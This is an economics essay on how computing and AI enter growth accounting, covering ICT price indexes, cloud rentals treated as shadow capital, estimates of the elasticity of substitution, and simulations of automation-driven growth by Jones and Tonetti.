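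For 2004–2014, ICT capital and purchased ICT services equalled 11.3% of labour income in the United States, and relative ICT prices fell 9.9% a year. The gain from using ICT was therefore about 1.1 percentage points a year. ICT also made up 5.6% of final output. Because the United States by then produced mainly software and services and very little hardware, Byrne and Corrado use the slower fall in software prices, 5.7% a year, to calculate the gain from producing ICT, and get 0.3 points. The total of 1.4 points is large in an economy where output per hour has historically grown about 2% a year.

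This is a projection for steady growth. Actual growth in American output per hour was much lower, only about 0.5% a year from 2010 to 2015. If ICT was adding 1.4 points, everything else combined must have been subtracting about 0.9 points. Byrne and Corrado also find that the industries which increased their use of ICT services most after 2007 didn't see a larger improvement in TFP growth. They suggest that firms were still adapting, that some spending was defensive, such as on cyber security, or that the recession had pushed struggling firms to adopt cloud computing early. These explanations are plausible, but Byrne and Corrado don't test them.

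The projection covers communication equipment, software and income from films and other digital entertainment, so computing hardware is only part of it. The production functions are also Cobb–Douglas, so ICT's share of costs stays the same however far its price falls. If the elasticity of substitution were below one, that share would shrink as the price fell, and the same rate of price decline would add less and less to growth.

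### What better price indexes change

Official price indexes understate how fast ICT prices fall. Byrne and Corrado estimate the gap at nearly six percentage points a year over 2004–2014. Correcting the indexes raises measured growth, but by much less than one might expect, and it lowers measured TFP growth.

Output per hour grows 0.22 percentage points a year faster, because the country produced more software and other ICT than the official figures showed. The contribution of ICT capital rises by more, 0.4 to 0.6 points, because firms also installed more computing power than those figures showed. The difference comes mostly from imports, since a computer made in Asia adds to American capital when a firm installs it but isn't part of American output.

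Because the price correction raises capital's contribution by more than it raises output, it lowers TFP growth by about 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Official TFP growth was 0.4% a year for 2004–2014, and Byrne and Corrado think the true figure was probably about 0.2%. The fall is larger outside the ICT sector, since the same correction raises TFP growth among ICT producers. Better price indexes therefore can't account for the productivity slowdown. They raise the share of growth attributed to computing and lower the share attributed to improvements elsewhere.

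Later work on software suggests a similar error. In *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology*, Fleming (2023) studies software that companies write themselves or commission from outside developers. Most of it has no market price, so Fleming infers one from the cost of programmers, cloud services and other inputs, less an estimate of productivity growth. By this measure, software prices fell 7.6% a year over 2015–2020, 6.5 percentage points faster than in the official index. The correction adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to GDP growth.

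### How renting hides computing capital

When a company buys a server, national accountants record an investment, and the server becomes part of the company's capital. If it rents the same server through a cloud service instead, they record the rent as an intermediate purchase, like electricity or paper. The company's computing capital then disappears from the statistics, even though the company uses as much computing as before. Accountants treat per-token payments to OpenAI or Anthropic the same way.

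Consider a retailer with annual sales of $100 million whose servers have a user cost of $5 million a year. It then switches to a cloud company that charges the same amount and, for simplicity, has no staff or electricity bills.

| $ million a year | Retailer owns servers | Retailer rents | Cloud company | Retailer and cloud company together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 | 5 | 105 |
| Purchases from other firms | 40 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
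| Value added | 60 | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Wages | 45 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Income of computing capital | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Income of other capital | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Total value added is $60 million either way, and computing's share of it is still 8.3%. But an economist looking only at retailing would conclude that shops had stopped using computing capital, while the $5 million would appear as profit in the cloud industry.

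Such payments have grown quickly. Byrne and Corrado estimate that purchases by other private industries of information, computer and wireless communication services rose from 0.7% of American GDP in 1995 to 1.9% in 2014. Fleming cites official data in which spending on cloud computing grew 38.7% a year between 2005 and 2021.

Cloud computing can also produce a real saving. Companies used to run one program on each server, which left much of the machine idle. Software that divides a server among many users lets the same hardware do more work, so cloud prices can fall faster than hardware prices until the machines are fully used. Byrne and Corrado treat this saving as a productivity gain because it comes from using capital better rather than having more of it.

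### Shadow capital

Bontadini and colleagues propose treating part of what firms pay for AI through the cloud as rent on "shadow capital", equipment and software that the firms use but don't own:

payments for AI services = rental price × shadow capital

They add these payments to the capital income of the industries that use AI and subtract them from that of the industries that supply it. In the retailer's case, this moves the $5 million back. But the formula probably moves too much, because real cloud companies also spend revenue on wages and electricity, which aren't capital income.

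The equation also gives the growth rate of shadow capital. If a firm's payments rise 20% in a year while the quality-adjusted price falls 40%, its shadow capital doubles. If the price index missed that fall, shadow capital would appear to grow only 20%. An accurate price index is therefore as important to the correction as moving the payments to the right industry. When Bontadini and colleagues add cloud payments back for the United States, the income share of digital capital outside the software industry rises appreciably, though they can't separate AI from ordinary cloud services in their data.

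The effect on measured TFP is harder to work out because recording rented computing as a purchase changes it in two opposing ways. It lowers the user's value added, which reduces measured TFP, but it also leaves out a fast-growing capital input, which increases it. Bontadini and colleagues expect the first effect to be larger while firms are adopting AI quickly, which would make official figures understate TFP growth among users.

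A simple calculation suggests that the two effects may nearly cancel. Suppose a firm's output grows 3% a year, computing makes up 5% of its costs and grows 20%, and its other inputs don't grow. If the firm owns its computers and buys nothing from other firms, computing contributes 1 percentage point of that growth and TFP grows 2%. If it rents them, statisticians subtract the rented computing from output, so value added grows (3 − 1) ÷ 0.95, or 2.1%. Measured capital doesn't grow, so TFP also grows 2.1%. Switching from owning to renting therefore removes the capital deepening from the firm's accounts but barely changes its TFP growth.

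Poor price indexes could also cause the opposite error. If the official index missed some of the improvement in cloud services and showed the firm's computing growing 10% instead of 20%, the firm's measured TFP growth would rise to 2.6%, with the increase reflecting progress made by its cloud supplier. There is therefore a strong case for using shadow capital to find where firms use computing, but the present accounts probably do not always understate users' TFP growth.

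Moving income between industries changes nothing for the economy as a whole as long as cloud companies earn only a normal return. If they earn more, as many owners of AI chips did during the 2026 shortage, capital's share of national income rises even though nobody is using more computing.

### What the 2025 national accounting rules change

The System of National Accounts is the international standard for measuring GDP. Its 2025 revision deals with part of the cloud problem, as Bontadini and colleagues explain. If a company has a long-term contract for dedicated cloud hardware and bears the risk of operating it, statisticians should treat the contract as a financial lease and count the hardware as the company's own investment. A software licence that lasts a year or more is also an asset of the company that holds it, even if the software runs in someone else's data centre.

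An AI developer that reserves a cluster of chips for five years might therefore record the chips as its own capital, depending on who bears the risk. A law firm that pays per token, or subscribes to an AI model without such a licence, would still record the spending as an intermediate purchase. These are the most common ways of buying AI, so most AI use would still not count as the users' capital under the new rules.

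Some rented computing already counts as investment under existing principles. If a bank rents chips to adapt a model that it will use for several years, the rent is part of the cost of creating a lasting asset, just like the programmers' wages. Statisticians have difficulty finding out how much of the bank's cloud bill was for that work and how much was for answering today's customers.

Cloud companies also move work between data centres automatically, so often neither the customer nor the statistical agency can tell which country's machines did a particular job. Because of this limitation, guidance published in October 2025 for agencies adopting the new standards recommends recording transactions according to who paid whom.

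## Does the share of income spent on computing fall as it gets cheaper?

In the United States, the share of income earned by computing equipment has fallen since about 2000, while the share earned by software has risen since 2017. Both have become cheaper, so price isn't the only thing that affects these shares. The most detailed recent attempt to isolate the effect of price finds an elasticity of substitution (σ) below one, which means that a lower price on its own reduces computing's share. But the data come from before firms used much AI, and the estimates may well be too low.

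### Computing equipment since the 1990s

Jones and Tonetti use Bureau of Labor Statistics data to chart the share of American private business income that goes to computers. The share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms have far more computing power than they did in 2000, but each unit earns so much less that computers receive a smaller share of income overall. Jones and Tonetti consider this exactly what one would expect if σ is below one.

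A similar chart in slides by Jones (2025) shows computing's share of GDP, which is why its scale runs only from 2% to 3.2%. Private business produces about three quarters of GDP, and three quarters of 4.3% is 3.2%, so the two charts probably show the same decline.

"Computers" in the chart must cover a wider group of assets than computer hardware. Oliner and Sichel put hardware's share of income at 1.4% in the early 1990s, and Jorgenson put it at about 1.5% later in the decade, both less than half of what the chart shows. Communication equipment probably makes up much of the difference. The chart probably leaves out software, because software's share has risen so sharply since 2017 that including it should have turned the series upwards.

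Official price indexes miss much of the improvement in hardware, but this barely affects the measured share because it causes two errors that nearly cancel. Suppose firms spend $100 million on servers every year, the servers lose 30% of their value a year through ageing, and owners need a 4% return. If server prices actually fall 26% a year, the machines in use are worth $207 million and have to earn 60% of that a year, or about $125 million. If the official index shows a fall of only 11%, statisticians will overvalue the machines at $265 million but assume they earn only 45% of their value, or $119 million.

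### How far below one?

The share's fall from 4.3% to 3.0% is small compared with the fall in prices. The table shows the value of σ that would produce the share's decline over 23 years if price were the only influence, and what the share would be today if σ were 0.5, the value Jones and Tonetti use for substitution between tasks.

| Yearly fall in the relative price of computing | σ that fits the chart | Share today if σ were 0.5 |
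|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 | 2.4% |
| 10% | 0.85 | 1.3% |
| 20% | 0.93 | 0.3% |

Official price indexes for servers and personal computers fell about 10% a year between 2004 and 2014, while the better indexes of Byrne and Corrado fell about 25% a year. Communication equipment prices have probably fallen more slowly. A σ of around 0.9 therefore fits the chart much better than 0.5.

Both values could still be right. Jones and Tonetti's 0.5 applies to a fixed set of tasks, but firms kept finding new uses for computers during this period. Each new use raised spending on computing at a given price, which would have offset much of the decline in computing's share of income that a σ of 0.5 implies.

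The late 1990s are harder to explain with a constant σ below one, because the share rose while prices were falling unusually fast. According to a National Academies account of Jorgenson's work on computer production, computers' share of output in dollars stayed roughly level while their prices fell about 40% a year, as one would expect if σ were one. Information technology had far smaller sales than the food industry, but it grew so quickly that it accounted for about 20% of economic growth after 1995.

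Measuring from the peak exaggerates the decline because the late 1990s were an investment boom. The share has fallen by only 0.7 percentage points from its pre-boom level of 3.7%.

### Software since 2017

Bontadini and colleagues, however, find that software's share of income in American nonfarm business has risen sharply since 2017. They calculate the income shares of digital assets from 1987 to 2024, and their definition of software includes research and development on software and AI.

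Most of that rise was in the industries that produce software, which make up only about 6% of the nonfarm economy. Elsewhere, the share of digital capital rose modestly, partly because manufacturers and research companies developed more of their own software. If cheap software were replacing other inputs throughout the economy, the increase should be much more widespread.

The rise in software is consistent with the fall in equipment, since they are different assets, but the cost of using equipment can also count as investment in software. When an AI developer rents chips to train a model, the rent is part of the cost of creating a software asset. The chips still count as the cloud company's equipment, but the developer's stock of software grows too. Some of the growth in software capital therefore comes from heavier use of hardware.

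When firms rent computing from cloud providers instead of owning it, the capital income moves to another industry but stays within private business, so the equipment share in Jones and Tonetti's chart hardly changes. But cloud payments make software look more concentrated among its producers than it is, because they receive the income from software that other industries use.

Adding cloud payments back as rent on shadow capital narrows the gap between software producers and other industries. Bontadini and colleagues consider this correction a lower bound, because it counts only what firms pay and omits other investment in AI models that the accounts don't record.

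Growth accountants usually treat everything left after wages, including profits, as capital income, so a software company with few competitors can have a rising capital share without using any more software. Market power may explain part of the increase since 2017.

### Separating price from everything else

A rising share doesn't prove that σ is above one. Software prices may be pulling the share down while new uses push it up by more. To isolate the effect of price, Bontadini and colleagues compare industries and countries in which the relative price of computing changed at different rates. Their equation, simplified to two inputs, is:

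change in computing's cost share = constant + γ × percentage change in computing's relative price

The constant reflects changes unrelated to price, such as new uses that spread through every industry. If γ is positive, the share falls when the price falls, and σ is below one.

The data cover nine industries in eleven European countries and the United States. Bontadini and colleagues average the yearly changes over 1998–2007 and over 2011–2019, which leaves at most 216 observations. They exclude the industry that contains software producers, because substitution may work differently there. They also exclude mining, utilities and construction, where land is an important input that the data omit.

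They estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.82 between ICT (computers, communication equipment and software together) and all other inputs, and 0.39 for software alone. If the relative price fell 10%, spending relative to other inputs would therefore fall about 2% for ICT and 6% for software.

With more than two inputs, a firm that buys cheaper computers may change everything else it uses as well. Bontadini and colleagues therefore also estimate Morishima elasticities, which measure how the ratio of two inputs responds when the price of one changes and the firm readjusts all of them. When the price of ICT changes, the elasticity is 0.59 for labour, 0.61 for buildings and other physical capital, and 0.65 for intangible assets other than software. All three are below one, so cheaper ICT loses cost share relative to each of these inputs. (One sentence in the paper has this backwards,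 but its equations and simulations have it right.)

The paper then simulates ICT prices falling by 10% a year. ICT's share reaches zero within 30 years, while labour's share rises. The share reaches zero because the equation subtracts a similar number of percentage points every year, however small the share has become. With a constant σ of 0.59, a share that starts at 4% would still be about 1% after 30 years, so the direction of the simulation is more informative than its end point.

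### Why these estimates may be too low

In the data behind the estimates, the price of using ICT fell only 0.6% a year in 2011–2019, while Byrne and Corrado found that server prices fell about 26% a year over much of that period. If the data understate every price change by the same number of percentage points, the error affects only the constant, not σ. But if the true changes were three times as large as the measured ones, the same movements in cost shares would imply a σ of 0.94 for ICT and 0.80 for software.

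As cloud services became cheaper, firms rented more computing and bought fewer servers, so the ICT share recorded in their industries fell even where they used more computing. Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that this biases estimates of σ downwards.

Growth accounts also commonly calculate the rental price of capital from an industry's profits. If this database does the same, a profitable decade raises both the measured price of an industry's computers and their share of income. Price and share would then rise together in the regression, which looks like a σ below one even if no firm has substituted anything.

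Firms also need time to reorganise before they can make full use of cheaper computing, so substitution may continue long after prices fall. Averaging over most of a decade should capture some of this delayed substitution, but perhaps not all.

Random errors in the price data have the opposite effect, because they hide the relationship between price and share and move the estimate towards one. The published tables don't give standard errors for the elasticities, so even the gap between 0.82 and one could be due to chance. The evidence that σ is below one is reasonably good, but we would need much better price data to support a value as low as 0.39 for software.

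### Estimates above one

Nordhaus uses a simpler method, and many of his estimates of σ are above one. For each kind of capital, he compares the change in its share of the value of all private capital with the change in its relative price. If the share rises 2.5% while the price falls 10%, σ is 1.25. He compares computers with other kinds of capital rather than with labour, and he uses shares of the value of the capital stock, not of income.

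| | 1965–1989 | 1989–2000 | 2000–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripheral equipment | 1.33 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Communication equipment | 2.05 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Software | 2.65 | 3.64 | 1.25 |
| Research and development | 2.96 | 387 | 1.93 |

The estimates for equipment fall below one after 2000, when the income share in Jones and Tonetti's data begins to decline. The estimates for software stay above one, which fits software's rising share but contradicts Bontadini and colleagues' estimate of 0.39.

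The method attributes every change in the share to price, so it gives an enormous estimated response when price hardly moved. This happened with research and development, where the figure is 387. The price of research changed at almost the same rate as other prices in those years, so Nordhaus was dividing the change in its share by a number close to zero. The figure implies that a 1% fall in the price of research would make firms do almost five times as much, which nobody believes.

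The same problem affects software, though less severely. Firms bought more software partly because the internet created new uses for it, and Nordhaus's method treats that growth as a response to price. Bontadini and colleagues remove any growth common to all industries, which could help explain why their estimate is so much lower.

It isn't obvious whether an estimate of σ should exclude growth in spending from new uses, because falling prices cause some of those uses. A company in 1990 couldn't have run a video service at any price its customers would pay. If cheaper computing made that service possible, its spending on computers is a response to price, even though an economist might classify it as a new use. Excluding all such growth gives a σ for existing uses. An estimate that includes it is closer to a long-run σ, but also counts growth that has other causes.

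Assumptions about technical change can determine whether the estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is above or below one. Nordhaus estimates σ between all capital and labour in American nonfarm business for 1948–2014. He gets 1.08 if he assumes that technical change favours neither input, but 0.66 if he allows it to favour one of them at a steady rate. He concludes that the data provide little, if any, evidence on this question. Estimates in the literature he reviews also fall on both sides of one, from about 0.7 to 1.25. Jones and Tonetti cite surveys with a median estimate of around 0.5.

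Nordhaus found only one major earlier study that estimated σ for information capital, a 1997 paper by Dewan and Min. Their estimate was slightly above one, but too imprecise to distinguish from one.

Households may respond more strongly than firms. Nordhaus calculates that if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1.25 and the relative price of computers falls 10% a year, their share of consumption would grow from 2.0% to 2.6% in ten years. He says this is almost exactly what happened after 2000. But he found no consistent pattern of rising shares with falling prices across six categories of information goods and services, including telephones and internet access. Across all 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929, goods that became relatively cheaper tended to lose share.

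### When labour's share falls too

When computing's share of income falls, labour's share doesn't necessarily rise. In *The impact of Moore's law on productivity slowdown and the labor share*, Emery-Xu studies American public companies using a large survey of their technology. Computation per worker is rising in these companies, but the income shares of computation and labour are both falling.

This combination affects what we can infer about σ from computing's share of income. Suppose labour's share falls from 60% to 54% and computing's from 4% to 3.6%. Both have dropped by a tenth, so firms spend as much on computing relative to labour as before, which is what happens when σ between the two is one. The difference has gone to other inputs or to profits. We therefore need to compare computing's share with labour's, not just with total income, to learn how easily computing replaces workers.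 Emery-Xu is still rewriting the paper, and its results may change.

### What data from before AI can reveal

The estimates of σ describe what firms did with spreadsheets, databases and cash registers. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models developing economies with the σ between AI and workers as the central parameter, and notes that the available estimates don't measure it because they concern traditional capital. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly objects that the broad estimates combine too many kinds of capital to reveal much about AI. It considers it more useful to link particular machines to the occupations that use them. Such research can explain why typing jobs declined while other clerical jobs grew, which a single σ for the whole economy can't.

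Bontadini and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a company that makes dance videos. Each video requires two tasks: dancing, and coding the software that turns the performance into a broadcast. Software might replace every programmer, which would be complete substitution within the coding task, but the company still couldn't sell a video without dancing. The σ that an economist estimates from the company's accounts mixes substitution within tasks with substitution between them.

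If machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, the estimate of σ reflects only how well one task can substitute for another. Old data would then be quite informative, because customers will want dancing in a dance video whether a person or an AI writes the code. But AI could also take over tasks that only people have done, for example by generating a convincing dancer. The remaining human tasks would then be fewer and different, and the old σ might no longer apply.

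AI might also change how firms combine tasks. Bontadini and colleagues compare this with Amazon, which replaced shop-based retailing with a different way of organising the whole business. They accept that such a change could push elasticities above one and reverse their simulation results. Estimates based on the years before AI can't show how likely this is.

AI's own share won't answer the question soon either. A new product starts with a share of almost zero, so spending on it has to grow for some years if it succeeds. Smartphones and social media went through the same phase. It would be more informative to look at the share spent on AI for a particular job, such as writing software, once firms have used it widely for several years, because most potential buyers would have adopted it by then.

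### Investment in AI and income from using it

Current spending on AI is not evidence about its share of income. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide sales of AI chips at about $180 billion in 2025, and sales have grown considerably since. Nvidia's revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026 is an annual rate of $463 billion, or about 1.5% of American GDP. That figure includes sales to buyers in other countries, but leaves out other manufacturers' chips and the cost of data centres.

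These figures measure investment, which depends on what buyers expect to earn in future years, whereas the income share in growth accounting measures what computing earns now. Bontadini and colleagues estimate worldwide revenue from AI software and services in 2025 at $72 billion: $19 billion for applications, $20 billion for access to models, about $6 billion for development tools and $27 billion for AI cloud services. The total is less than 0.1% of world output, and some of it pays for wages and electricity rather than computing capital.

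The faster investment grows, the further income should lag behind it. If chips lose 10% of their value a year through ageing, new chips get 33% cheaper each year, and owners need a 10% return, a year's use costs about half of a chip's value. If buyers had spent $180 billion at the start of every year for a long time, the chips in use would be worth about $450 billion, and owners would need to earn $225 billion a year from them. If spending had instead doubled every year to reach $180 billion, the chips would be worth only about $260 billion, and owners would need $128 billion. Owners therefore need much less income than they invest during a boom, but revenue in 2025 was even lower than that.

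Some of the missing income is hard to see because it appears in the advertising revenue of companies such as Google and Meta, which also use AI chips to improve their own search results and advertising. Expected growth has to account for the rest.

Those expectations may be very high. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of conference call on AI investment*, the economist Jessica Wachter estimates a productivity boom of about 2.7 times, compared with 5% for a typical increase. She stresses that this applies to AI capital, not the whole economy.

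Investment in data centres and equipment raises GDP during construction, whatever they later earn. In *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*, Klein (2025) compared spending on data centres, computers and communication equipment with its trend from 2011 to 2022, and found that spending above the trend made American GDP 0.2% to 0.3% larger in the second quarter of 2025. Bivens, in a briefing for the Economic Policy Institute, adds that demand also grows because people who own AI shares spend more when share prices rise. Both effects would reverse if investors lost confidence, even if firms used as much computing as before.

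Growth in the quantity of AI doesn't show what share of income is spent on it either. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, finds that the AI sector's quality-adjusted output grew by more than 2,500% in both 2024 and 2025, because of more data centres, better chips and more efficient algorithms. If spending tripled in one of those years, a 26-fold rise in quantity would mean that the price fell by 88%. Of these changes, only the tripling of spending would affect AI's share of income. An 88% fall is also far larger than the one Zhu found in posted AI prices, which shows how much such growth rates depend on the method of adjusting for quality.

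In the forecasts of Bontadini and colleagues, AI's share of income could grow very quickly while the share of all software rises much more slowly. In their base case, revenue from AI software and services reaches about $1.9 trillion in 2035, 27 times its 2025 level. If the price of constant capability kept falling 38.5% a year, customers would be using more than 3,000 times as much capability as in 2025. Attributing all of that growth to price would imply an elasticity of demand of about 1.7, roughly twice the σ of 0.82 that the paper estimates between ICT and all other inputs. But the whole software market grows only about 7% a year in the forecast, from $1.24 trillion to $2.43 trillion. Spending on software without AI features drops from $1.03 trillion to nothing as vendors build AI into their products, so much of the new AI revenue replaces existing spending on software. If world income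 in dollars grew 5% a year, software's share of it would rise by only about a fifth in ten years.

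## Growth when other inputs hold output back

If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below one, as the most detailed recent estimates suggest, even unlimited computing would raise output by only a finite amount, because other inputs would hold it back. Economists call these inputs weak links. Production needs all of them, they substitute poorly for one another, and the scarcest one limits total output. The idea comes from Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Charles Jones gives the example of a machine that can invert a matrix almost instantly but still needs a person to decide which matrix to invert.

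A finite gain can still range from under 1% to many times current output, depending on σ and on how much of the economy computing takes over.

### The gain from an unlimited input

The CES production function, with C for computing and X for all other inputs, can be written as:

Y^ρ = a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·X^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so C^ρ shrinks towards zero as C grows. With unlimited computing, only the second term on the right remains. In a competitive market, each term's portion of the right-hand side equals that input's share of cost. If computing's share is s, the second term is 1 − s of the total, so Y^ρ falls to 1 − s times its old value. Taking both sides to the power 1/ρ gives:

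output with unlimited computing = current output × (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to software and to cognitive work. They put software at about 2% of American GDP and assume that cognitive work earns half of labour income, or a third of GDP. The table shows the gain in output for both, and for computing equipment, which currently earns 3% of income.

| σ | Software (2%) | Computing equipment (3%) | Cognitive work (33%) |
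|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 3% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 10% | 240% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 32% | 3,700% |

In slides for a May 2026 talk, Charles Jones says that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share, so infinite software would make Americans 2% richer. This rule is right only when σ is about 0.5. The gain is less than half as large at 0.3, the value in Jones and Tonetti's model. It is ten times as large at 0.9, the value that best fits the decline in computers' income share. Conversable Economist reports Jones's calculation that GDP would rise 19% if AI replaced 50% of all inputs. The formula gives that figure at σ = 0.2, but at 0.5 GDP would double.

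With a higher σ, it also takes more software to get close to the limit. If σ is 0.5, ten times as much software would raise output by 1.8%, out of a possible 2%. If σ is 0.9, ten times as much would raise output by 4%, out of a possible 20%, and a million times as much would raise it by 15%. In that case, cheaper software could keep raising output for decades.

The 2% figure for software is probably too low for this purpose. It comes from the publishing industry, which includes software companies but not the programmers who work for banks and car makers.

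The formula also assumes that the amount of every other input stays the same, which matters most for cognitive work. An AI that did all of it would free half the workforce. Suppose these people moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there. Labour in those jobs would double, and with σ at 0.3, output would be multiplied by:

[1/3 × 2^(−7/3) + 1/3]^(−3/7) = 1.48

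The gain is then 48%, compared with 19% if the displaced workers do nothing. The true figure would be lower than 48%, because not everyone who loses an office job would make a good electrician, but there is no reason to expect it to be as low as 19%.

### Why capital's share can stay steady

The formula keeps the set of automated tasks fixed, but over time machines take over tasks that people did. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu model how this affects income shares in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024). As Jones and Tonetti summarise the result, automation raises capital's share of income while better machines lower it. These effects can offset each other, so shares may stay steady during rapid technical progress, even when automation is far from complete.

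A simple case shows how. Let σ between tasks be 0.5, let all automated tasks be alike, and let all human tasks be alike. Effective capital is the number of machines multiplied by their productivity. Then:

capital's income ÷ labour's income = (automated tasks ÷ human tasks)² ÷ effective capital per worker

| | Effective capital per worker | Tasks automated | Capital's share | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
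| Start | 2 | 50% | 33% | 100 | 100 |
| Better machines only | 4 | 50% | 20% | 120 | 144 |
| More automation only | 2 | 59% | 50% | 109 | 82 |
| Both | 4 | 59% | 33% | 146 | 146 |

Better machines make the output of automated tasks abundant, which lowers its price and moves income to the human tasks that are still scarce. Automating more tasks moves income back toward capital, because the same machines produce less of each task when spread over more of them, and workers crowded into fewer tasks produce more of each. When both happen together, output rises 46% and capital's share of income doesn't change.

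In the table, σ is 0.5, but someone who saw only the first and last rows might conclude that it was one. Because income shares can be similar at two dates even when σ isn't one, the stability of capital's share of American private business income from 1950 to 2000 is weak evidence about σ. That share was 35% in 1950, 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. Computers have lost income share since 2000 because they improved faster than firms found new tasks for them. If AI led firms to find new tasks faster than computers improved, computers' share could rise without any change in the σ between tasks.

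In the table, automation alone cuts wages by 18%, but wages rise if machines also improve enough. Benjamin Jones (2026) makes a related argument in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, that falling prices and bottlenecks could make automation good for workers. Charles Jones uses radiologists as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but there are more of them today and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

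### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use a richer version of this model to ask how much automation contributed to American growth. In their version, firms assign each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper, and people and machines can each improve at different rates on different tasks.

In this model, the switch from people to machines adds nothing to productivity when it happens. A warehouse replaces a sorter with a robot once the robot costs no more, say $20 an hour for the same work. On that day the warehouse saves nothing. But if the robot's cost falls 3.6% a year relative to the worker's, ten years later the work costs $14 instead of $20. The benefit of automation is that a task moves from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Jones and Tonetti put this into a growth-accounting formula:

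TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate)

Baseline growth covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity, such as new products. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures are roughly 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%. So people improved hardly at all, and machines improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The lack of improvement in people is less strange than it looks, because the official data already exclude gains from better education. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate today would be than a 1950 graduate at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

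Output and income data alone can't separate the progress of machines from that of people. Jones and Tonetti therefore assume that the tasks firms automate at any time use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as complex mathematics, tends to be easy to automate, while walking and seeing are hard to automate. People are slow at work they find hard, so the tasks that are easy to automate tend to use a lot of labour.

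The assumption matters because workers whose task is automated move to other tasks, which raises output per worker even if nobody gets better at any task. If firms automate 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year and σ is 0.3, this effect adds at least 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percentage points, to annual growth in labour's effectiveness. In the data, labour's effectiveness grew only 2.3% a year, which leaves nothing for baseline growth.

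The 1.7% comes from ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that reads sources and writes reports. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one at various dates. By its estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

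They then calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, because ever more output from the same third of tasks is worth very little. TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87% lower. This supports the weak-links view of computing because it implies that better machines raise growth mainly when firms can use them for new tasks. The next table shows how the result depends on σ and on ChatGPT's dates.

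| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, half the automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' yearly lead over people, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| TFP growth lost without automation, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | no figure |

A loss of more than 100% means TFP would have fallen. Automation is important at all three values of σ, but this is much less clear if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two. In that case the method no longer shows that machines improved much faster than people, and nearly all growth could have come from other sources. An error of that size seems quite possible when an AI model is judging what fraction of a task firms had automated in 1957.

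The instructions to ChatGPT may also have caused an error in the other direction. The published example, for car making, limits the list to tasks that the industry performed in 1950 and still performs today. This leaves out every task that firms have since dropped, such as developing photographic film at newspapers. If firms make much of their progress by reorganising production to do without slow tasks, this method misses that progress.

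The dates ChatGPT gave at least conflict with a high σ between tasks. At σ = 0.9, automating 1.7% of human tasks a year would add 17 points to annual growth in labour's effectiveness, so baseline productivity would have had to fall more than 10% a year, which is absurd. If the dates are roughly right, the σ of 0.9 that fits computers' share of income must partly reflect firms using computers for new tasks. The low values in the first table therefore apply to a fixed set of uses, and the higher ones may be a better guide to the effects of cheap software over several decades.

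### Two simulations

To study future growth, Jones and Tonetti model automation as a feedback loop. The economy spends part of its output on research, and the resulting ideas improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output and, with it, spending on research.

One simulation continues the pattern of private business since 1950, and growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. The other assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Income can't be infinite in reality, but the result shows that nothing in the equations stops growth from accelerating.

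The paper is preliminary and its numbers keep changing. The table compares Jones and Tonetti's January version and Jones's matching February slides with the March version and with Jones's May slides.

| | January–February | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow case: income above its old trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Slow case: income above its old trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Fast case: growth in 2030 | not in the slides | 6.1% | 7.3% |
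| Fast case: growth in 2040 | not in the slides | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The estimates of past automation have changed too. A summary of the two economists' February talk (Balsinde 2026, in *Past Automation and Future AI*) attributes around half of past growth to automation and puts machines' lead at 5 points a year. The fast simulation has become faster, while the slow one has remained slow throughout.

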